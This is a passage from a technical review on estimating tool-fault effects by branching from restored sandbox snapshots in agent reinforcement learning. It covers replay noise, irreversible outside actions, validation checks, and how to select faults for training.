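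Li and colleagues also froze two outside sources of variation. The first is the package index, from which an agent downloads software. A local mirror fixes the version and contents of every package on the day the task enters the collection, so later continuations install the same files. The second is web traffic during tests, which affects a small minority of tasks. The system records each request and response while the correct solution runs, then replays the responses in later runs, matching requests by method, address and content. If a request has no match, the system reports an error and Li and colleagues exclude the task.

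A fault experiment could use the frozen package mirror as it is, but it would need a different rule for requests that have no recorded response. An agent that receives a wrong price may check another website, and that request would not have been recorded. Dropping such runs would remove the agents that noticed the fault and make the fault look more harmful than it is. A simulated service that can answer any request avoids this problem.

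#### Adding replay errors on purpose

Some variation survived the filter, for example in tests that depend on the order in which the file system lists files. To see how much such variation matters, Li and colleagues added more of it during training. In 5% or 10% of replayed steps, they replaced the tool output with one drawn at random from the outputs recorded in repeated runs. The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified:

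| Replayed steps with a resampled output | CRR, one alternative run per decision (%) | CRR, two alternative runs (%) | GRPO, which doesn't fork (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.2 | 36.6 | 33.4 |
| 5% | 35.6 | 36.0 | 33.4 |
| 10% | 34.8 | 35.4 | 33.4 |

With 10% of the outputs resampled, CRR lost half its 2.8-point lead over GRPO. The decline is gradual, but each figure comes from one training run, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

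Using two alternative runs added 0.4 to 0.6 points at each noise level. It also added 0.4 points when there were no replay errors, so the gain doesn't show that averaging repairs them.

The test covers only the milder kind of error. Its replacement outputs came from the task's own recorded runs, so on the whole they favoured neither the real action nor its alternative. The average advantage moved by just 0.01 at the 5% level and 0.02 at the 10% level. An expired login or a missing server would push many runs in the same direction, and Li and colleagues warn that averaging more continuations can't correct such a systematic error. A shift of 0.02 would also matter more when estimating a weak fault's effect of 0.05.

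### Actions that a restore cannot undo

Even a perfect copy of the sandbox leaves out what the agent has done to the outside world. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a scheduling assistant in *DART*, a system that decides when an agent may safely return to an earlier point. The assistant first reads three people's calendars and proposes some meeting times, then picks one and sends invitations. If the calendar data turns out to be stale, the software can easily restore the first stage and run it again. But the invitations have already gone out, and the new list of times may not include the one they mention.

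They prove a general version of the problem. If later work has used the output of earlier work and is already final, redoing the earlier work can't guarantee a consistent result unless the system also cancels, compensates for or redoes the later work.

DART therefore checks for such dependencies before it restores anything, and restarts the whole task if there are any. Yang and colleagues compared it with restores in LangGraph, a common library for building agents. Both methods always succeeded in three of the four kinds of test case. In the fourth, where later steps of a scheduling task had already used the result, the LangGraph restore failed every time. DART succeeded after repeating one action, while starting over took a median of 25.5 actions.

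In a wider check of 47 attempted restores, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12. It blocked seven because they would have gone back past an irreversible action, and five because finished work depended on the part to be undone. All 47 decisions were correct, but the researchers wrote the rules about dependencies and irreversible actions by hand and checked the outcomes against their own specifications, so the result mainly shows that the method works when those rules are right.

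DART is designed for recovery after a failure, whereas a fault experiment restores the same point many times. Outside actions taken after the snapshot cause problems, while earlier ones are part of the original state too. Suppose eight continuations, four clean and four faulted, each pay for a subscription on the same real account, and the verifier requires exactly one charge. Only the first to finish can score 1. If the clean runs go first, the clean arm may score one out of four and the faulted arm zero, even if the fault is harmless. When the snapshots come from ordinary training episodes, the original run may already have paid before the first copy starts.

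Services often prevent duplicates by recognising repeated requests, but this may not work after an agent is restored. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, explains that a restored agent writes slightly different requests each time, so the service treats them as new. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey provide any way to roll back.

*ACRFence* (2026) describes a way to protect the outside world from restored agents by recording every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the record. If the new call has the same purpose, the agent receives the recorded response and the call doesn't run again. If the purpose differs, as when a payment has a new recipient, ACRFence blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. It also warns an agent that is about to reuse a consumed credential.

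These rules prevent double payments but would distort a fault experiment. An agent that reads a wrong fare may try to book a different flight, and ACRFence would block that call while letting the clean agent's usual booking through with its recorded response. The two arms would then differ in how the safeguard treats them as well as in the fault. Running a simulated copy of the service inside the sandbox is safer because each continuation then has its own bookings and payments.

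### Checks to run before trusting an estimate

#### Replaying the same actions

A first test applies Li and colleagues' definition directly. The experimenter restores a snapshot twice, runs the same recorded actions in both copies, and compares the tool outputs and final files between the copies and with the original run. This needs no model calls, but it covers only the recorded actions.

Batch-invariant kernels allow a broader version of this check, in which the model chooses the actions. With identical seeds, two copies should produce exactly the same text until a tool returns something different, so the search for the cause should start with that tool. The experimenter should then switch back to separate seeds to measure the fault's effect.

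#### Two clean arms from one snapshot

The second test samples two clean arms from each snapshot and subtracts one success rate from the other. Their true difference is zero, so a clear average difference across many branch points means something other than the fault makes the arms differ. The second clean arm should be run as much like the faulted arm as possible, on the same machines, at the same point in the schedule, and through the fault injector with the fault switched off.

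In the running example, with four continuations per arm, this raises the number of steps per branch point from 120 to 160. Across 51 branch points, the average difference between the two clean arms would have a standard error of about 0.04, so the test can detect a shift of 0.10 but not one of 0.03. If the arms agree, the experimenter can combine them to make the final estimate more precise.

This test can't detect damage common to both clean arms. If every restored copy loses its login, the two arms will still agree.

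#### Restored runs against uninterrupted runs

To find damage that all the restored copies share, the experimenter must compare them with runs that were never restored. The experimenter lets each original episode continue after the snapshot and compares its score with the average score of the restored clean arm. Each prefix gives only one uninterrupted score, so the comparison is noisy. With four restored continuations per branch point, the difference has a standard error of about 0.07 over 51 branch points, and reducing it to 0.025 takes about 400. During training, the original episodes require no extra compute, but the experimenter must include the failures as well as the successes.

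Taking a snapshot can change the original run. Guo and colleagues found this when they tested Planarian, their system for undoing agents' actions, on three video games. A version that saved a snapshot after every game step but never returned to one scored higher than the agent without snapshots, probably because the pauses changed the timing of the game. Comparing the run with a few episodes without snapshots would reveal such an effect.

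Comparing success rates alone can miss a problem. In the login example with ten steps left, the restored clean agent finishes in nine steps, so it succeeds as often as the original agent, but the estimated fault effect is wrong by 1. Comparing step counts would show that the restored agent needs three more steps. It also helps to apply the fault in some uninterrupted runs and compare them with the restored faulted arm, because the error formula includes that difference too.

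#### Reporting the replica floor

Matteson recommends that every study of this kind report a replica floor, which takes only one extra batch of runs. For a fault experiment, the floor is the difference between two clean arms, calculated the same way as the difference between the clean and faulted arms.

The floor matters most for claims about individual states. If the policy succeeds 70% of the time from a state, two clean arms of four continuations each will differ by at least 0.50 about 24% of the time. A study that finds a difference that large at 30% of its branch points has therefore found little beyond chance. Readers can see this only if the study reports both the 24% and the 30%.

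## Which faults should the estimates select for training, and what do they miss?

A reliable estimate of a fault's effect measures how much the fault hurts the current policy. A trainer also needs to know how much the policy can learn from the fault, which may be nothing even when the fault is very harmful.

### Why a large effect is not enough

Suppose a service permanently refuses permission for the only tool that can book a flight. The clean arm succeeds 80% of the time and the faulted arm never does, so the effect is 0.80, the largest possible in that state. But GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, so if every attempt scores 0, every credit is zero and the weights don't change.

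Groups like this are common. In the training tasks of Chen and colleagues, 38% would have had no variation in score if failed runs hadn't earned partial credit for the required actions they completed. Some of their episodes block every route to the goal. The right response is to stop and hand the problem to a person, but the benchmark's verifier gives no credit for that. The agent escalated in 23.7% of episodes before it met these cases and in 33.3% afterwards, though Chen and colleagues don't take this as proof that it learned when to stop. These faults would be more useful for training if the verifier rewarded honest stopping.

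A fault that the agent always recovers from is no better, because every attempt scores 1. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested whether recovery advice helps agents finish tasks in a GitLab installation after a tool error. Revised advice helped GPT-4o mini, but two stronger models, Sol and Claude, already completed the recoverable cases. Training the stronger models on those cases would probably teach them little.

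Between these extremes, a fault's usefulness for training depends on how often a group of attempts contains both successes and failures. A group of eight contains both 99% of the time if the agent recovers half the time, 57% if it recovers one time in ten, and 15% if it recovers one time in fifty.

Adding clean episodes to the group doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues put eight clean and eight faulted attempts in each group and score them together. A fatal fault then produces a difference in scores, but only between clean and faulted attempts. With scores of 0 or 1, all faulted attempts get the same negative credit, which discourages whatever the agent did after the fault without favouring any better response.

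### Three scores from the same branches

One branch point provides enough data for three different scores. Let f be the recovery rate, the share of faulted continuations that succeed.

- The effect is the clean success rate minus f.
- Closeness to one half is f(1 − f), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent recovers half the time.
- The gap to the best recovery seen is the score of the best faulted continuation minus f. With scores of 0 or 1, this is 1 − f if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does.

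The following invented faults all hit the same state, where the policy succeeds 80% of the time without a fault. The recovery rates are exact, as if the experimenter had sampled a very large number of continuations:

| Fault | Recovery rate | Effect | Closeness to one half | Gap to the best recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout that clears on a retry | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Stale fare | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
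| Two conflicting fares, with no way to tell which is right | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Lost payment confirmation | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Permission refused, with no other route | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each score ranks a different fault first. The effect is largest for the refused permission, from which the agent can't learn to recover. Closeness to one half is greatest for the conflicting fares, where success is a matter of luck. Attempts at that fault get different scores, so training changes the weights, but in random directions. The gap is largest for the lost payment confirmation, from which the agent rarely recovers although recovery is possible.

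A score based on how close the success rate under a fault is to one half also leaves out the clean arm. If the policy succeeds half the time with or without the fault, the fault gets the highest possible score even though it does no harm. Training from that state might still be useful, but the agent would be learning the task rather than how to handle the fault.

The gap is unreliable when estimated from only a few continuations. With a recovery rate of 0.10, four continuations all fail 66% of the time, and the estimated gap is then zero. The gap also doesn't distinguish skill from luck, which is why the conflicting fares score 0.50.

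A stronger agent is a better reference point. *SWE-growth* (2026) injects bugs into working code and has a student model attempt each repair several times. If the student doesn't always succeed, several frozen teacher models attempt the same repair with the same tools and limits. The method then looks for tasks that the student sometimes solves and at least one teacher solves more often. The conflicting fares would show no gap between teacher and student, because both can only guess. For a tool fault, the teacher would have to continue from the student's saved state and conversation, which requires additional runs.

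Research on unsupervised environment design, which generates training levels for agents in games and simulations, has studied similar scores. One is regret, the gap between the policy's score and the best achievable score. Another is learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves about half the time. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes regret as theoretically principled and learnability as more empirically motivated. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats both as ways to find environments that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current policy.

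The evidence on tool faults doesn't clearly support choosing faults with pass rates near one half. In Chen and colleagues' results, a model with recovery advice in its prompt passed 36.8% of episodes with garbled responses, and reinforcement learning added only 1.0 percentage point. For errors about unknown or missing fields, the pass rate was 27.5% and the gain was 12.5 points. Garbled responses had the pass rate closest to one half of the nine error types, but gained the least. However, all nine pass rates lay between 26% and 37%, and the gains come from a single training run. Chance also tends to produce this pattern, because an error type whose initial pass rate was overestimated will appear to gain less.

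A reasonable rule would use the effect to screen out faults that do nothing, the recovery rate to screen out those the agent nearly always or never recovers from, and the gap to a stronger agent to rank the rest. None of these scores reflects how often a fault occurs in real use, so a trainer would also want to weight the faults by frequency.

### Harmless faults that look severe

All three scores contain noise, and choosing the highest ones favours faults whose noise happened to be large. Suppose a fault is harmless, the policy succeeds half the time in both arms, and each arm has four continuations. An apparent effect of at least 0.5 requires the clean arm to have at least two more successes than the faulted arm. If clean successes and faulted failures count as heads, the eight continuations are equivalent to eight tosses of a fair coin, and the condition holds when at least six come up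 heads. That happens in 28 + 8 + 1 = 37 of the 256 possible outcomes, so about 14.5% of such harmless faults would look severe.

Most of the chosen faults can be harmless. Suppose a trainer tests 100 faults, of which 90 are harmless and 10 lower the success rate from 0.75 to 0.25. On average, 13 of the harmless faults and 7 of the harmful ones reach the threshold of 0.5. The estimated effects of these 20 faults average 0.60, but their true effects average only 0.17. Lists of important tokens in Matteson's study were unstable for a similar reason.

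The remedy is to estimate the chosen faults again with fresh continuations and discard the first estimates. Each fault was chosen partly for its high first estimate, so averaging the two estimates would keep part of the error. The clean arm needs new continuations too, because if several faults share a clean arm and all four of its runs succeed by luck, every one of those faults will look more harmful than it is.

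In the example, the first round takes 800 continuations. Retesting the 20 chosen faults with 16 continuations per arm takes another 640, for a total of 1,440, compared with 3,200 for testing all 100 faults that way. But the first round misses about 3 of the 10 harmful faults. Lowering the first threshold to 0.25 would keep about 9 of the 10, but would let through about 33 harmless faults and raise the total to about 2,100 continuations.

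Selection error is smaller if the trainer chooses kinds of fault, using each kind's average effect over many branch points, rather than single combinations of fault and state. Some error remains. If 20 kinds were all harmless, and each average came from 51 branch points and had a standard error of 0.05, the kind that looked most harmful would still typically show an effect of about 0.09.

### Training from damaged or half-finished states

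Once a trainer has chosen a fault, training can start from the state saved just after it. *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, but it restores only text and uses the model's own errors rather than tool failures. When an attempt contains a bad tool call, the method appends an error message to the conversation, samples a new group of attempts from that point, and trains the policy on their scores with ordinary GRPO.

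A model with 8 billion parameters scored 46.75% on a test of multi-turn tool use, compared with 42.75% for ordinary GRPO. Its success rate after an error rose by 5.7 points on average, and its success rate in runs without errors rose by 1.75 points, so learning to recover didn't make it worse at ordinary runs.

The size of the gain is uncertain even when both methods make the same number of updates with the same compute per update. With 432 updates each, the new method scored 46.75% and GRPO scored 41.75%. With 312 updates each, they scored 46.12% and 43.75%. GRPO did worse with more training, which suggests that some of the five-point gap at 432 updates is noise.

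Much of the gain also came from the error messages, which a second language model wrote after seeing the correct call, with instructions not to reveal it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with one generic message, accuracy was 44.00%, so resampling alone added 1.25 points and the specific messages added another 2.75. Human raters judged 96% of 100 sampled messages free of leaked answers, but even a message that doesn't leak the answer can be more helpful than what a real tool returns. Training with an unexplained timeout would probably give a gain closer to 1.25 points.

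#### Starting near the end of a successful run

When the agent almost never succeeds from the start of a task, a trainer can begin from later states. Li, Wang and He (2026) call this a rollback curriculum in *Save, Load and Learn*. Training starts from states near the end of a successful run and moves to earlier ones as the policy improves, until the agent can solve the whole task.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report that introduced the method, also uses continuations to find the steps that matter. It samples continuations from just before and just after a step of the successful run. If the success rate is much lower before the step, the current policy hasn't mastered it. The gap between the two success rates estimates the difference between two state values. This is the closest published use of branching to choose where to train, but it measures the importance of the agent's actions,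 so it doesn't test whether the approach works for faults.

On one very hard task, ordinary sampling produced no successes during training, while the rollback curriculum produced many and eventually taught the policy to succeed from the beginning of the task. A version that starts from several points at once also outperformed ordinary sampling on a small set of tasks. The full method also trains the policy to imitate steps from the successful run, so imitation may account for part of the gain.

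The same project throws out training episodes with temporary service failures or inconsistent tool responses. This is compatible with training on faults because the failures arise differently. In ordinary training, one attempt in a group may meet a failure that the others don't, so its low score is weak evidence about its actions. When every continuation starts from the same fault, the differences between their scores come from the agent's responses and from chance.

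#### Does the inherited conversation help?

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) started agents from the states left by failed attempts at command-line tasks. A weaker model, GPT-4o mini, made the attempts, and other models then tried to finish the tasks. Their average success rate was 11.2%, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark. Part of the drop may be because the tasks GPT-4o mini failed were harder than average.

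A comparison of three kinds of starting point avoids this problem. Agents that inherited only the damaged environment did worse than agents with a fresh start. Adding a summary of the earlier actions lowered success further, and adding the full history lowered it most.

*ContinuityBench* interrupts agents partway through a task and restarts them from the live environment, which lowered average success from 41.7% to 28.0%. The restarted agents did better with a summary alone than with a summary plus the full history in 11 of 18 comparisons. If the two were equally good, the summary alone would win at least 11 comparisons about 24% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the history hurts.

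A fault experiment should keep the conversation. Letta's agents inherited the mistakes of another model that had failed, whereas a branch inherits the policy's own work up to the fault. Removing the conversation would also put the agent in a situation it doesn't meet in ordinary use. But if a wrong tool result has misled the agent for several steps, part of the harm is in the conversation itself, and an agent that starts after those steps has to learn to doubt its own history.

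### No direct test of the choice

No published study appears to have trained a policy on tool faults chosen by branched estimates and compared it with one trained on random faults. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) collects failures from agents' runs on nine public benchmarks and injects them at random, so it chooses faults for realism. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* also injects failures at random, but it tests the trained model only in an environment without failures, so its results don't show whether the model got better at recovering from them.

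The closest comparison of random and chosen faults involves automated cars merging onto a highway, and it uses neither language models nor branching. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) trained a driving policy with random errors in the positions and speeds that the cars observe, then froze the policy and trained a second agent to choose the errors. The cars' reward fell steadily as that agent learned, which the researchers take as evidence that random faults are not enough. The experiment shows that random training left weaknesses, but most policies would do worse against an opponent that looks for their weak points.

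### What branching cannot see

First, the estimates miss precautions that an agent could learn to take before a fault. In the earlier flight example, the fault did much less harm if the agent had already noted the fares from a second source. Training only on continuations from step 40 would never reward the agent for noting the fares. Selecting faults by these scores can also exclude those for which preparation matters most. If a fault deletes the agent's files and the agent has no backup, no continuation recovers, so closeness to one half and the gap are both zero, but an agent that made a backup at step 10 would have recovered.

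It is best to use branches to choose the faults, then train on those faults in full episodes so that credit can reach the earlier steps. A trainer can also branch from an earlier step and schedule the fault for later, so that the continuations can differ in how they prepare for it. This extra test is worth running on a fault that is harmless in some states and fatal in others, even when its recovery rate is zero.

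Estimates for single faults also miss the effects of combined faults. In the VERSE experiments of Wang and colleagues, two faults at once turned solved runs into failures in 81.0% of 780 paired injections, compared with 35.7% for single faults. The comparison is uneven because the pairs came from only three combinations, while the 35.7% covers all fifteen kinds of fault. Two independent faults that each caused failure 56% of the time would together cause it about 81% of the time. The result therefore shows that estimates for single faults can't replace estimates for pairs, but not that the faults made each other worse.

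Branching can measure the combined effect of two faults with four arms from one snapshot: no fault, each fault alone, and both together. Testing every pair is harder, since fifteen kinds of fault make 105 pairs. Testing only faults that do harm alone would save compute but miss some of the worst combinations. For example, losing one of two equivalent tools may do little harm, while losing both makes the task impossible. A trainer could test pairs that block alternative routes to the same information, plus a random sample of the others.

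Branch points also come from states the current policy reaches. A better policy gets further into its tasks, uses tools the old one never called, and meets faults in states that have no estimates. The old estimates go out of date too, because a fault that once did harm may become easy to survive. The obvious answer is to re-estimate regularly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this for game levels, keeping a pool of those with the highest regret and updating their scores whenever the policy trains on them. Zhang and colleagues use the most recent errors first for the same reason, and found that accuracy fell when corrective updates became too rare.

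Re-scoring known faults doesn't find new ones, so the trainer should keep testing random faults too. A method described in *DiscoGen* trains on a mixture of high-scoring and random levels, which guards against stale scores and selection error. Successful runs by a stronger agent can also provide branch points that the current policy doesn't yet reach, as in the rollback curriculum.

A trainer who tests as many faults as the budget allows will test mostly late ones, because early faults take more steps to measure. The policy may then learn to recover when few steps are left but get little practice at the longer recoveries that early faults require. Late faults may also look more harmful because the agent has less time to retry.

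A trainer can prevent this by deciding how many faults to test at each stage of the task, based on where tools fail in practice, before considering how much computation each test takes. The rollback curriculum had the same problem because it works backwards and finds an early decisive step only after testing all the later ones. *Let It Flow* instead started continuations from several points spread along the run, which left fewer samples for each point.
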